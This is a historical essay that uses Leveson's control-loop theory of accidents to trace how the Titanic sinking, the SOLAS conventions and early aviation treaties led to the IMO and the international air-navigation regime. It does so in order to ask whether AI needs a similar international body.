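# How accidents and crises led to international safety bodies for ships, aircraft and nuclear technology, and whether AI would need one

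## What an international safety controller does

Three international organisations look after the safety of technologies whose dangers cross borders. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) deals with ships, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) with civil aircraft, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) with nuclear technology, above all the risk that states divert nuclear material to weapons. All three began work between 1947 and 1958, and each followed years of accidents or alarms. Governments now face the question of whether artificial intelligence needs a similar body, and whether they would set one up before a disaster forced them to.

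An organisation can have a headquarters, a budget and an annual assembly and still control very little, so comparing these bodies requires a test of what counts as control. Safety engineering provides most of that test. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has spent decades on a theory of accidents that describes valves, pilots, companies and ministries in the same terms.

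### The control loop

Leveson's accident theory is called STAMP, for System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. Older safety engineering treats an accident as a chain of failures. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, and the tank bursts. An engineer can break this chain with thicker steel or a barrier. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes accidents that fit this model poorly. The Mars Polar Lander shut off its descent engines 40 metres above the planet because its legs produced sensor noise as they unfolded, and the software interpreted the noise as a touchdown. No part had broken, and the engineers knew the legs would produce the noise, but nobody had written it into the software's requirements.

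Cases like this led Leveson to treat safety as a problem of control. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) explains accidents as failures to adequately enforce the limits that keep a system safe, such as a minimum distance between aircraft or a maximum temperature in a reactor. A controller is any person, computer program or organisation that acts on a process to keep it within such limits. It does so through control actions, such as a command to open a valve, and receives information about the process as feedback. The controller chooses its next action based on its picture of the state of the process, which Leveson calls the process model, even when that picture is wrong.

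Leveson and Thomas also report a case from the University of Graz that shows how much a controller depends on feedback. The rudder pedals in a flight simulator there kept breaking, although the same pedals held up well in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it stops. The simulator did not reproduce the dip, so the pilots had no sign that they had stopped, and they braked longer and harder than they needed to. Stronger pedals or stricter training would not have supplied the missing feedback.

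### Levels of control

Most systems contain many such loops, one above another. Operators control the machinery, a company controls its operators, and a national regulator controls the company. Commands travel down and feedback travels up, so the operators and the company are each both a controller and part of the process that the level above controls.

*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) examines the 2014 explosion of a Shell chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands, where the controllers at every level had a false or incomplete picture of the plant. The operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with a chemical called ethylbenzene. They thought the restart was going too slowly and added heat, but their instruments did not show how fast the temperature was rising. Designers and operators both believed that ethylbenzene could not react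 with the catalyst in the reactor. Earlier tests had shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them. The company had already had similar incidents at other plants, without an explosion, but had not used that experience to correct the hazard analysis at Moerdijk. The Dutch regulators, partly because they lacked money, used their annual inspections to confirm that the company had the right written procedures and made only a few spot checks on whether anyone followed them.

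An international body would make a fourth level, but it fits the scheme less neatly than the other three. Leveson's general diagram of a regulated industry stops at the national legislature. An international body has authority over a government only as far as that government has agreed, and its members are the same governments that are supposed to follow the rules they write. Leveson and Thomas warn that an arrow in such a diagram shows only that a channel for commands exists and does not imply that anyone obeys them. They give the example of a pilot who disregards air traffic control to keep a flight safe. Governments also disregard international rules, sometimes for less defensible reasons than safety.

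Other researchers have applied the same method to AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) uses it on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) models the governance of public algorithms as a hierarchy of control loops.

### A ship with too few lifeboats

An invented ferry, the *Marigold*, has 900 people aboard and lifeboat seats for 600. In this example, a convention (a treaty among many states) requires a seat for everyone on board, and every country involved has accepted it.

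The ferry's master can count the lifeboats any morning, and he tells the company there are too few. The company added cabins for 300 people last winter and would lose a season's income if it took the ferry out of service to fit more boats. It does nothing, even though its feedback is nearly perfect.

The next controller up is the flag state, the country that registers the ship and whose law governs it. Two years ago its surveyor found room for 600 people and seats for 600, and signed a safety certificate that was correct at the time. The flag state has heard nothing since. It could take strong control actions, such as fining the owner or withdrawing the certificate, but it sees no reason to because its records show a ship in good order.

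Then the *Marigold* calls at a foreign port. According to IMO's *Conventions*, officials of other states normally accept a ship's certificate as proof that it meets the standard. The current ship safety treaty, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) of 1974, allows them to go further when there are "clear grounds" for believing that the ship does not match its papers. The port inspector counts the bunks and lifeboats and holds the ferry until it can sail without danger to the people aboard. Under this system, called port state control, a country inspects foreign ships that enter its ports and detains them if necessary. The inspector could not, however, penalize the *Marigold* for breaking a rule in international waters, because only the flag state can do that. Inspectors also see only the ships that enter their ports, so the owner may move the ferry to a route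 where nobody inspects it.

The international body is the furthest from the ship. If the port sends it a report, its staff cannot board the ferry, fine the owner or keep the ship in harbour. IMO states that it "has no powers to enforce conventions". Its member states, meeting in its committees, can write rules. They might require an owner who adds cabins to have the ship surveyed again before it sails. That would be a sensible control action because it would repair the feedback that failed. But the rule would be addressed to governments, and it would change nothing aboard the *Marigold* until the flag state put it into law and sent a surveyor.

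Without the convention, the flag state's own law would set the number of lifeboats by the size of the ship, and 600 seats would satisfy it. The port inspector would count the same bunks and boats but have no common standard to check them against. The *Marigold* could legally leave with 300 people who have no lifeboat seat, much as the Titanic legally sailed in 1912 without enough seats for everyone aboard.

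### What counts as real control

A body has real control only when its rules bind, it can find out whether people keep them, and breaches have consequences. In the control loop, rules and penalties are control actions and inspection is feedback. In the *Marigold* case, each party lacked at least one of these three conditions. The flag state had a binding rule and penalties but no up-to-date information. The port inspector in the second version had the information but no rule. The master had the information and the rule but no way to penalize the company for ignoring him.

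The body need not hold all these powers itself. In shipping, governments write the rules together but inspect and punish separately, while the IAEA sends out its own inspectors. Whether the organisation or its member states hold a given power often differs between shipping, aviation and nuclear technology. Leveson places responsibility, authority and accountability in a single loop, in which the controller holds responsibility, its control actions are its authority, and accountability works at least partly through feedback. International arrangements tend to divide the three among different bodies. Leveson and Thomas note that when several controllers share a process, any of them can step in quickly, but any of them may also assume that another is dealing with a problem. If a port trusts the flag state's certificate and the flag state relies on ports to catch bad ships, a ship like the *Marigold*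 can get through for years.

This measure is a matter of degree. A body whose inspectors only read documents, as the Dutch inspectors mostly did, has formal feedback but gets little useful information from it. The measure is also narrower than Leveson's idea of control, which includes insurance, the courts, professional culture and self-interest. An insurer that refused to cover the *Marigold* might have more effect than a treaty, and much sooner. The measure covers formal powers because an international body can acquire them and a historian can find out when it did.

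Leveson and Thomas describe STAMP as a set of assumptions about how accidents occur. Most of the praise for the tools built on it comes from their developers, and Leveson concedes that there have been very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP, the hazard review commonly used in the process industry. This section therefore uses STAMP as a vocabulary.

### Four ways for a control action to fail

The best-known of those tools is STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which analysts use to look for problems before an accident. They first decide which losses they want to prevent. Then they draw the control structure, ask how each control action in it could lead to a dangerous state, and look for reasons why that might happen. Leveson and Thomas list four ways a control action can be unsafe and claim that the list is provably complete, although each way has subdivisions. Their running example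 is an automatic brake on an aircraft. The lifeboat rule in the right-hand column is an invented parallel.

| Failure | Automatic brake on an aircraft | International lifeboat rule |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The brake does not engage during the landing roll | No convention requires a seat for everyone |
| Wrong | The brake engages during a normal take-off | The convention sets the number of boats by the size of the ship |
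| Mistimed | The brake engages too long after touchdown | The convention takes effect after the ship has sunk |
| Wrong duration | The brake releases before the aircraft has slowed enough | The convention lapses, or outlives the kind of ship it suited |

Leveson and Thomas insist on worst-case reasoning. A backup brake on the aircraft does not excuse a fault in the automatic one, because the backup may fail too. By the same logic, careful lifeboat checks at some ports do not make up for the lack of a common rule. They also distinguish a loss from a hazard, which is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are bad enough. The *Marigold* is in that state on every crossing, but in calm weather no loss follows. A missing control action can therefore go unnoticed for a very long time, often until a ship sinks.

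For ships, aircraft and nuclear technology, the relevant failures are control actions that were missing or came too late. An international rule can be wrong or last too long only once it exists. National governments were already regulating ships and aircraft before the international bodies existed, some of them strictly, but nothing above them bound them all. Leveson writes in *Engineering a Safer World* that where safety depends on active intervention, someone has to detect the danger, measure it, interpret the measurement and respond, all before the loss occurs. A disaster also provides feedback, which governments rarely overlook, but it comes after the loss. An international body founded in response is too late for the people who died, though it may be in time to protect everyone else. Whether it is tolerable to wait for a disaster depends on how large the first loss is.

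Acting too early is the same kind of failure. Governments that write detailed rules before they understand a technology may set the wrong requirement and then find it hard to change. This gives some support to the case for waiting, as long as people can recover from the first accident.

### How a treaty comes to bind

Part of the delay comes from how states make treaties. After negotiators agree on a text, the conference adopts it, which IMO describes as concluding only the first stage of a long process. States then sign. A signature alone can bind a state if the treaty provides for this, but most treaties among many states let governments sign subject to ratification. A state that signs this way is not yet bound, but it must not act to defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it does not mean to join. To ratify, a government formally consents by depositing a document with the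 treaty's keeper, often after its parliament has passed the necessary laws. Ratification began as a safeguard when communications were slow and a government could not easily check whether its envoy had exceeded his instructions. A state that missed the period for signing can join later by accession, which has the same effect as ratification. The treaty usually enters into force only after a set number of states have ratified it, and from then on it binds only those that have ratified.

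Each step can take years. The convention that created the IMO needed twenty-one states to join before it could take effect. According to i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, a conference in Geneva adopted it on 6 March 1948, and it entered into force on 17 March 1958.

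## The Titanic, the first ship safety treaty and the founding of the IMO, 1912–1958

At an international marine conference in Washington in late 1889, almost sixty years before the Geneva conference, governments considered creating a permanent international body for shipping. States had already founded similar bodies in other fields, including the International Telegraph Union in 1865, a meteorological organisation in 1873 and the Universal Postal Union in 1874. The delegates concluded that a permanent maritime commission was not expedient "for the present", but did not openly state why. According to IMO's *Convention on the International Maritime Organization*, the shipping industry distrusted any attempt to control it and wanted to keep its commercial freedom.

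The legal scholar Khan (2017) puts more of the blame on Britain in *The International Ice Patrol*. British governments were used to writing their own rules for ships and inviting other countries to adopt them, and they delayed or openly resisted projects to write rules jointly. Legal doctrine also hindered common rules, because a ship on the high seas was subject only to its flag state's jurisdiction.

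Shipping companies took some safety measures themselves. In 1854 two steamers, the Arctic and the Vesta, collided in fog off Newfoundland, and more than 300 people died. The following year the American naval officer Matthew Fontaine Maury proposed separate one-way lanes for steamers crossing the Atlantic. The five main transatlantic companies did not adopt such lanes until 1898, under a private, voluntary agreement.

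Ice was also a known danger. Khan counts at least 14 ships lost to ice and 40 seriously damaged between 1882 and 1890. In 1909, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Proceedings* (2012), the US Hydrographic Office published a study of ten years of iceberg sightings, showing icebergs in the shipping lanes. The French maritime lawyer F. C. Autran had warned in 1906 that the great liners had become floating towns of up to 2,500 people, and that an accident to one would put many lives at risk. In terms of the control loop, there was feedback but no controller above the flag state to receive it.

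### Lifeboats for half the people aboard

The Titanic struck an iceberg at 11.40 p.m. on 14 April 1912 and sank two hours and forty minutes later. By the US Senate's count, 710 of the 2,224 people aboard survived; other sources differ slightly. The ship had 1,178 lifeboat places according to the Coast Guard's history, or 1,176 according to the Senate's report, enough for just over half of those aboard. With a full load of 3,547 passengers and crew, two in three would have had no place in the lifeboats.

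British law allowed the Titanic to sail without enough lifeboats for everyone aboard. In 1894 the Board of Trade, the government department that regulated shipping, had set the number of boats by tonnage, and its highest class covered every ship above 10,000 tons. The Titanic measured 46,328. A ship in that class needed 16 boats, plus some extra capacity in rafts and floats, and the extra requirement shrank if watertight bulkheads divided the hull. Under these rules the Titanic needed places for 756 people. Its owner, the White Star Line, provided over 400 more than that.

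The original design allowed for more lifeboats. According to the Coast Guard's history, 32 were planned, on davits (the cranes that lower them) able to handle 64, while Khan gives 48. The ship sailed with 16 and four collapsible ones. The Coast Guard's historian blames J. Bruce Ismay, the head of the line, who preferred more first-class cabins. In Khan's account, the company thought more boats would spoil the look of the ship, take up walking space and perhaps frighten passengers. People in the industry also expected a ship with watertight compartments to float long enough for a few boats to ferry everyone to a rescue ship.

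The Titanic's lifeboats had room for some 470 more people than survived, so a shortage of boats was not the only problem. The captain had cancelled that Sunday's boat drill. The crew launched the first boat more than an hour after the collision, and the last two collapsible boats reached the water only as the ship went down. A writer in The Spectator (1914) compared lowering a boat from a liner's upper deck in a high sea to lowering it from the top windows of a tall house. The writer also noted that the passengers who died when the steamer Volturno burned were the ones who had taken to the boats. The writer still wanted boat room for all, but argued that wireless telegraphy had saved many more lives by bringing other ships to the scene.

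### Two inquiries

The US Senate voted for an inquiry on 17 April, and a subcommittee held its first hearing in New York on 19 April, four days after the sinking. The senators questioned 82 witnesses and reported on 28 May. The British hearings opened in London on 2 May under Lord Mersey, a former judge, and his report followed on 30 July. His inquiry sat on behalf of the Board of Trade, the department responsible for the lifeboat rules.

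The British report found that the ship had been going too fast for the ice and had not kept a proper watch. The American senators harshly criticised the Board of Trade for lax rules and hasty inspection. According to Khan, neither inquiry could establish legal negligence by the builders, owners or crew, because the law at the time required so little of them. The public had expected the inquiries to find someone to blame, but both found defective rules instead. The American report's first recommendation was therefore more legislation.

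Khan thinks public pressure probably explains the unusual speed. Lawrence Beesley, a survivor, wrote to The Times demanding that no ship leave a British port without lifeboat seats for everyone aboard, that passengers drill with the crew of their own boat, and that liners slow to a few knots among icebergs. The companies reacted before the governments did, and within weeks every major North Atlantic line was advertising lifeboats for all. But the advertisements were not binding, and the lines competed hard to fill ships that cost nearly as much to run half empty as full.

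### The convention of 1914

According to The Spectator, the German Emperor proposed an international conference, and Britain, which had long obstructed such projects, agreed to host it. Khan and the Coast Guard both say it opened in London on 12 November 1913. The National Archives' *The Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS)* gives 23 November, but Khan cites the minutes of the opening session, so 12 November seems more reliable. At that session, Sydney Buxton, the minister in charge of the Board of Trade, told the delegates that the conference had come about because of the Titanic. Lord Mersey presided over the conference.

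Representatives of thirteen states signed the convention on 20 January 1914. Several came from the shipping industry, which had helped defeat the idea of a commission in 1889 and now helped write the rules. They included directors of steamship lines from the Netherlands, Denmark and the United States and the manager of an American shipyard. The president of the American seamen's union walked out. A writer in The Spectator supposed that he objected to a rule that could require any crew member to learn to handle boats.

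Much of the treaty reads like a list of what went wrong on the Titanic. The Government of Sweden's *Internationell konvention rörande betryggande av säkerheten för människoliv till sjöss* (1914) prints the authentic French version, the source of most of the rules below.

| On the Titanic | Rule of 1914 |
|---|---|
| Boat places for about half the people aboard | Places in boats or on pontoon rafts for everyone, throughout the voyage |
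| Close to top speed at night, after at least six ice warnings | At night, with reports of ice on or near the route, the master must slow down or steer well clear |
| The captain cancelled the boat drill | Each crew member has emergency duties, with drills before and during the voyage |
| Water spilled over the tops of the bulkheads | Limits on the length of watertight compartments, strictest for the largest passenger ships |

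The compartment rule was the most technical. Marine Review's *Safety at Sea* (1914), a digest for shipbuilders, sets out the method. The designer drew a line three inches below the deck to which the bulkheads rose and worked out, for each point along the hull, how long a stretch could flood before the sea reached that line. The calculation assumed that water would fill 60 per cent of a cargo hold, 80 per cent of a steamship's engine room and 95 per cent of the passengers' quarters. The result set the maximum length of each compartment. Under this standard, a passenger ship of about 500 feet had to stay afloat with any two neighbouring compartments open to the sea.

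The wireless rules reflected the argument in The Spectator. Faster ships with 200 or more people aboard had to keep an operator or a trained listener on duty around the clock if they crossed more than 500 sea miles between ports. So did all ships in the transatlantic trade that were required to carry wireless. Any master who received a distress call had to go to the rescue, or record in the log why he had not.

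The convention also had large gaps. Most of its rules applied only to powered ships carrying more than twelve passengers on international voyages. Governments could exempt routes that stayed within 200 nautical miles of a coast. The construction rules applied in full only to ships whose keels were laid after 1 July 1915. For older ships, governments only had to look for possible and reasonable improvements.

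The conference's rules on routes hardly went beyond the 1898 agreement. A British memorandum had offered stronger options, the strongest being for governments to order ships to follow fixed lanes and take responsibility for making sure they did. The delegates instead let companies choose their own routes and required only that they publish them. Governments promised to use their influence to get other owners to follow the main lines' routes. The National Archives' summary describes those routes as compulsory for owners, which overstates what the states agreed to.

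The convention also set up no organisation. Each government would pass the rules into its own law, survey its own ships and issue them with safety certificates. Britain would do some of a secretariat's work, receiving the lists of exempt routes and circulating news of inventions. The Spectator's writer expected commerce to enforce the rules, reasoning that they would raise every line's costs but that no company could survive without a certificate, so competition would stay fair. This was a reasonable guess about the rich North Atlantic trade, but it depended on every flag state issuing its certificates honestly, and no higher body could have checked that they did.

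### Five ratifications

The convention was due to take effect on 1 July 1915, provided that governments ratified it by the end of 1914. Since the delegates had been nearly unanimous, The Spectator's writer took ratification for granted. Then the First World War began. According to the official treaty record, UK Parliament's *Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea*, Britain ratified on 30 December, together with Australia, Canada and New Zealand. Four neutral countries, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden, followed on 31 December, the last possible day. The other eight signatories, including Germany, France and the United States, did not ratify. *The International Conference on Safety of Life at Sea, 1914* (Phillips and Sirkar, 2012) attributes this to the war, which led many governments, including the American one, to suspend their efforts.

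Even Britain's ratification came with a note in which the Foreign Secretary, Edward Grey, reserved the right "in case of necessity, to defer" enforcing some of the provisions until the fighting was over. According to Khan, most of the other ratifications also carried far-reaching reservations.

Sources disagree on whether the convention ever came into force. The British treaty record lists it as in force from 1 July 1915. Khan notes that, as worded, it should have bound the five ratifying states among themselves, but that governments seem never to have treated it that way. IMO's *History of life-saving appliances requirements* and Phillips and Sirkar state that it never came into force. In practice this last view is right, since no government appears to have relied on the convention against another.

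Khan reports that shipping still followed most of the treaty's rules voluntarily, and that Britain, France, the United States and the Scandinavian countries passed extensive rules of their own based on it. About two-thirds of the American Seamen's Act of March 1915 dealt with lifeboats and their crews. HM Coastguard's *How the loss of RMS Titanic changed safety at sea* also points to Britain's Merchant Shipping Act of 1914, which backed the requirement of lifeboats for everyone. These laws are firmer evidence of the treaty's influence than the voluntary compliance, because after 1912 the lines had their own commercial reasons to carry more boats. The lack of a treaty in force may have made little difference to passengers on British or American liners. It mattered more on ships whose governments had passed no such rules, and it left states without a shared standard to hold one another to.

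### The International Ice Patrol

The ice patrol that the convention described was already operating. In the weeks after the sinking, the US Navy sent two cruisers, the Chester and the Birmingham, to look for icebergs near the Grand Banks of Newfoundland and warn passing ships. In 1913 the Navy could not spare them, so the Revenue Cutter Service, the forerunner of the US Coast Guard, took over with two cutters, the Seneca and the Miami. Britain sent the trawler Scotia to study the ice, and the Board of Trade and the steamship companies shared the cost.

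Shipowners had good reason to like this arrangement. The patrol cost them nothing and left their captains free to choose their own course. Moving the lanes further south lengthened the crossing by about two hours at the Titanic's speed, and owners resisted it except when ice was in the way. In control-loop terms, the patrol provided only feedback. Its cutters could tell a captain where the ice was but could not make him slow down.

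In the convention, the thirteen states invited the United States to run the patrol, a service to study the ice and another to destroy drifting wrecks, and they divided the cost. Britain was to pay 30 per cent, and Germany, France and the United States 15 per cent each. The other nine contributors, including Canada, would cover the remaining quarter, paying 2 to 4 per cent each. Any contributor could stop paying after 1 September 1916 with six months' notice.

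Britain, on behalf of several nations, asked the United States to patrol in 1914 and 1915, and President Woodrow Wilson gave the order on 7 February 1914, less than three weeks after the convention was signed. The two cutters took turns, each spending 15 days on station, six days travelling and nine days in Halifax for repairs and supplies. The patrols continued in 1915 and 1916, although the convention still lacked the ratifications needed to give them a firm legal basis. The states that had ratified it accounted for only about two-fifths of the agreed contributions. The United States suspended the patrol in 1917 and 1918, while it was at war, and resumed it in 1919.

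According to the Coast Guard, no ship that heeded the patrol's warnings has ever struck an iceberg. Khan reports no loss of life or property to icebergs in the patrolled area, though ships there have had minor collisions. In 1959 the Danish ship Hans Hedtoft struck an iceberg off Greenland, outside the area, and sank with all 95 people aboard. The record is impressive, but the Coast Guard is assessing its own patrol, and radar and aircraft have changed navigation since 1912.

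Khan finds that even today no state has a legal duty to help pay for the patrol, and that contributors stay mainly because, if one left, the others would have to cover its share. In 1913 the patrol's instructions were to inform any ship it could reach, but since January 2017 American law has limited the information to American ships and the ships of countries that have paid. Khan doubts that this restriction is compatible with the current safety convention.

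### The conventions of 1929 and 1948

Britain reopened the matter in 1927 by sending the other signatories a memorandum on the progress it had made in ship safety since 1914. Delegates of 18 nations then met in London for six weeks in 1929 and signed a new convention on 31 May. Marine Review (1929), a trade journal, reported that they had reaffirmed the 1914 principles on watertight compartments and had fifteen years of experience at sea to draw on. It added that measures that would "throttle the industry" had never had any chance of being adopted.

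The delegates meant the new convention to replace the old one on 1 July 1931. Britain gave effect to it through the *Merchant Shipping (Safety And Load Line Conventions) Act 1932*, and it entered into force in 1933, according to Ships & Ports' *The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea*. It had about sixty articles on construction, lifesaving equipment, fire, wireless, navigation aids and the prevention of collisions. Apart from the two-year delay, it was the first of the safety conventions to take effect as planned, 21 years after the Titanic sank.

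By 1948 advances in shipbuilding and radio had made the 1929 convention outdated, and Britain invited governments to a third conference. On 10 June they adopted a new convention, which covered more kinds of ship in greater detail and took effect on 19 November 1952. Replacing the whole treaty was a clumsy way to keep up with technology. IMO's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), 1974* later introduced tacit acceptance, under which an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough states object.

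The 1948 convention assigned a task to a body that did not yet exist when the convention took effect in 1952. According to the text in the Philippine Supreme Court E-Library, a government that suspended the rules and later restored them had to notify "the Organization", which would then inform the other governments. This was the new shipping body, whose founding treaty governments had approved three months before the convention was adopted.

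### A consultative organisation

The Geneva conference of February and March 1948 met because governments were building a family of United Nations agencies. Civil aviation, food, education and health already had their own, but shipping did not. The delegates named the new body the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization (IMCO). It became the IMO in 1982, partly because "consultative" suggested that its members could only talk.

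Article 2 of the 1948 treaty limited the organisation to "consultative and advisory" functions, a restriction that its members removed only decades later. It could draft conventions, recommend them to governments and call conferences, but it could not adopt a treaty itself. Every member would have one vote in an Assembly that met every two years. A Maritime Safety Committee would deal with construction, equipment, collisions, dangerous cargoes and the investigation of accidents. Eight of its 14 seats went to the largest shipowning nations.

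The founding treaty mentioned safety only briefly, at the end of the organisation's first aim. Most of the text on aims concerned commerce. The organisation was to encourage governments to drop discrimination and unnecessary restrictions against foreign shipping, and to consider complaints about unfair practices by shipping companies. These clauses drew most of the objections. Some governments saw them as interference with free enterprise, or feared for their own shipping industries and laws. Others suspected that the few countries that dominated shipping had written the treaty for their own benefit.

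The treaty creating IMCO needed 21 ratifications, including seven from states with at least a million gross tons of shipping each. Its founders had hoped to get them fairly quickly. By the mid-1950s the delay was causing concern, because the 1948 safety convention already needed revision and oil pollution had become a problem. In 1954 a London conference adopted a convention on oil pollution and assigned it to IMCO, which did not yet exist. In March 1958, Egypt and Japan provided the last ratifications needed.

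Many states joined on conditions. Several declared, in identical wording, that the organisation could contribute in technical and nautical matters, but that they would have to consider leaving if it moved into purely commercial or economic ones. The organisation had been designed largely for trade, but by the time the first Assembly met in January 1959, so many states had made such reservations that it had to drop its commercial aims and confine itself to technical work, above all safety. Its first major task was a new safety convention, which states adopted in 1960.

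The Titanic was a catalyst for the 1914 safety convention, but it contributed only indirectly to the creation of the IMO. After decades of failed negotiation, thirteen states signed a detailed text 21 months after the sinking, and the ice patrol had started within weeks of it. Yet the 1914 delegates created no permanent body, even though they had the public's attention and the industry's goodwill. The immediate cause of the IMO's creation was the institution-building that followed the Second World War. This history makes it hard to accept the usual account, given by Jeffrey Lantz, a director at the U.S. Coast Guard, that the Titanic was the catalyst for governments to create the organisation. The sinking did lead to a series of safety conventions that needed a body to look after them, and even the governments most suspicious of IMCO could agree on that work. In 1959, nearly 47 years after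 the sinking, the organisation could draft and recommend rules, but it could not require any state to adopt them, inspect a ship or penalize an owner.

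## Aviation law between the wars and the founding of ICAO, 1919–1947

Governments signed the first general treaty on flying in 1919, the year regular international air services began, so they had hardly any airline accidents to learn from. ICAO grew out of a 1944 conference where the main dispute was over routes and fares. These events fit poorly with popular accounts of aviation, which often follow the pattern of the Titanic story and say that governments created an international body to make flying safe because aircraft had crashed.

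### The Paris Convention

The First World War had made aircraft good enough to carry people and goods quickly over long distances, and had shown what they could do as weapons. ICAO's *The 1919 Paris Convention* gives both as reasons governments wanted common rules. From 1917 France, Britain, Italy and the United States had worked together on a committee that coordinated aircraft production and considered the limits of commercial aviation, with German developments particularly in mind. After the armistice Albert Roper, an aviation expert in the French government, suggested that states continue to cooperate. On 25 January 1919 Georges Clemenceau, president of the Paris Peace Conference, proposed an aeronautical commission to the main Allied powers.

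Twelve delegations began work on 17 March. They spent much of their time on military questions, above all how to keep Germany from rebuilding an air force. For the civil rules, they started from British and French drafts and drew on a 1910 diplomatic conference in Paris. On 13 October 1919, 27 states signed the Convention Relating to the Regulation of Aerial Navigation, usually called the Paris Convention.

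The convention's first article recognised that every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the air above its territory. An aircraft crossing Europe therefore enters one state's airspace after another, unlike a ship on the high seas. The U.S. Senate's *International Air Navigation* (1919) reproduces the text as it stood a month before the signing. In that version, each party promised the others' aircraft innocent passage in peacetime, but it could close areas for military reasons, fix the route a foreign aircraft had to take, and refuse its consent to any international airway over its land. It could warn a pilot near a closed area by firing three shells that burst in white smoke along the course he should take. Aircraft from states outside the convention could enter only with special, temporary permission, which gave governments with airlines a strong reason to join.

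Eight technical annexes had the same legal force as the articles.

| Annex | Subject | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Marks on aircraft | Letters for nationality and registration |
| B | Airworthiness | Conditions for a certificate that the aircraft is fit to fly |
| C | Log books | Separate records for the journey, the aircraft and the engines |
| D | Lights, signals and air traffic | Two powered aircraft meeting head-on both turn right |
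| E | Licences | A new pilot glides down with the engine off and lands within 150 metres of a set point |
| F | Maps and ground marks | Uniform signs on charts and on the ground |
| G | Weather | How states collect and share weather reports |
| H | Customs | Papers to show when crossing a border |

Each party had to recognise airworthiness certificates and pilot's licences that another party issued under these rules, but it could refuse a foreign licence held by one of its own citizens for flights over its own territory. Local officials could check an aircraft's papers whenever it took off or landed in their country.

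The convention also created a permanent body, the International Commission for Air Navigation (ICAN), which could amend the annexes by a large majority vote. ICAN settled disputes about the technical rules and circulated information on weather, radio and medicine. It formally belonged to the League of Nations, but ICAO reports that the League never tried to exercise authority over it. ICAO also credits ICAN with administrative, legislative, executive and judicial powers. This overstates ICAN's role, because its duties did not include inspecting aircraft or punishing pilots. Each state agreed to enforce the traffic rules on everyone flying over its territory and on its own aircraft anywhere, and to punish violators.

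Ratification took until 1922. Roper helped the process through a series of meetings of aviation officials, eleven of which took place before the convention took effect. By 1 June 1922 the French foreign ministry had received fourteen ratifications, seven of them from the British Empire, and the convention entered into force on 11 July. ICAN opened its first session the same day.

### The states outside

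The United States helped draft the convention but never became a party to it. One obstacle was the convention's link to the League of Nations, which the US Senate kept the country from joining. Soviet Russia had no seat at the peace conference, and the Soviet Union never became a party to the convention either.

Neutral states could join by declaration, but Germany could not. A state that had fought in the war and taken no part in the negotiations had to belong to the League or win a vote of the existing parties. Until 1923 that vote had to be unanimous. Germany entered the League in 1926. In June 1929 ICAN approved changes to eight articles, including those on foreign aircraft and the admission of new members, according to the amended text of the *Convention Relating to the Regulation of Aerial Navigation* (1919). Even so, the British list of parties in UK Parliament's *Convention for the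 Regulation of Aerial Navigation* includes Germany's wartime allies Austria and Bulgaria but not Germany.

Governments in the Americas wrote their own treaty. A conference of American states in Santiago decided in 1923 to set up a commission on commercial aviation, and a later conference adopted the commission's draft as the Havana Convention in early 1928 (dates from ICAO's *International Aviation Organizations Working Alongside ICAN*). The Havana Convention rested on the same principle of sovereignty as the Paris Convention but had no technical annexes and no permanent commission to keep standards up to date. Each state decided for itself what made an aircraft airworthy or a pilot competent, so an airline flying from Europe to the Americas passed from a region with common technical rules into one without them.

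Thirty-seven states eventually ratified the Paris Convention, but Bolivia, Chile, Panama and Iran withdrew, leaving 33 parties in 1940. ICAN's meetings were interrupted during the Second World War, and ICAO's *ICAN's Global prospects reduced to regionalism* counts 29 sessions between July 1922 and October 1946. As the title suggests, ICAN became a regional body rather than a global one.

### The collision over Picardy

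The accident most likely to have changed the rules of the air was a collision between two airliners on 7 April 1922, three months before the Paris Convention took effect. At the time, the airlines between London and Paris flew about six services a day and carried 20 to 40 passengers in total, according to Historic Wings (2013). A French Farman Goliath was flying from Paris to London with two crew and three passengers, and a British de Havilland DH.18 was flying the other way with mail, a pilot and a steward. Guinness World Records' *First mid-air collision of airliners* notes that both pilots were following the same road because visibility was poor. They were flying low to keep it in sight, at about 400 feet according to a newspaper report in New Zealand's Papers Past archive. The aircraft collided in mist near the village of Thieuloy-Saint-Antoine in Picardy, and all seven people died.

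Within about a week, six British, French and Dutch airlines met at Croydon, London's airport, with some of their pilots and two British Air Ministry officials. They resolved that aircraft should keep to the right of a route, and that new airliners should carry radio and give the pilot a clear view ahead. Belgium, France, the Netherlands and Britain also defined their air routes. According to Afterburner's *7 April 1922*, the French airline's chief pilot and a colleague began work on a panel of instruments for flying without sight of the ground, and finished it the same year.

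The text of 1919 told pilots to keep to the right of an officially recognised air route when it was safe and practicable, and to proceed with caution in fog. Its drafters wrote these rules two and a half years before the Picardy collision, when there were very few airliners. ATC 100 Years' *1922, Picardy, France* describes the Croydon resolutions as the first rules on the way to air traffic control, and Historic Wings traces rules still in use today to the crash. These accounts may be right about airline practice, but they put the history of international law in the wrong order.

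The convention was not yet in force that April, but it received the last of the ratifications it needed within eight weeks. The crash may have led one or two governments to ratify sooner. ICAO credits the ratifications to Roper, who had been gathering support since 1920.

Like the steamship companies' lane agreement of 1898, the Croydon resolutions committed only the companies that agreed to them, which came from three countries. The decisions on routes by four national governments probably mattered more. The 1919 rule that pilots keep to the right of a route applied only to recognised routes, so it would have done little for two pilots who were steering by a road. Once governments had defined the routes, pilots could follow the rule.

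ICAN itself did not change the route rule in its first year. HM Stationery Office's *Convention for the Regulation of Aerial Navigation* (1923) lists the amendments the commission adopted in July and October 1922. Aircraft circling an aerodrome now had to fly anticlockwise, except in distress. The night signal ordering a pilot to land changed from shells bursting in red to shells bursting in green. Pilots and navigators in public transport had to be between 19 and 45 years old, and every member of an airliner's operating crew needed a medical examination.

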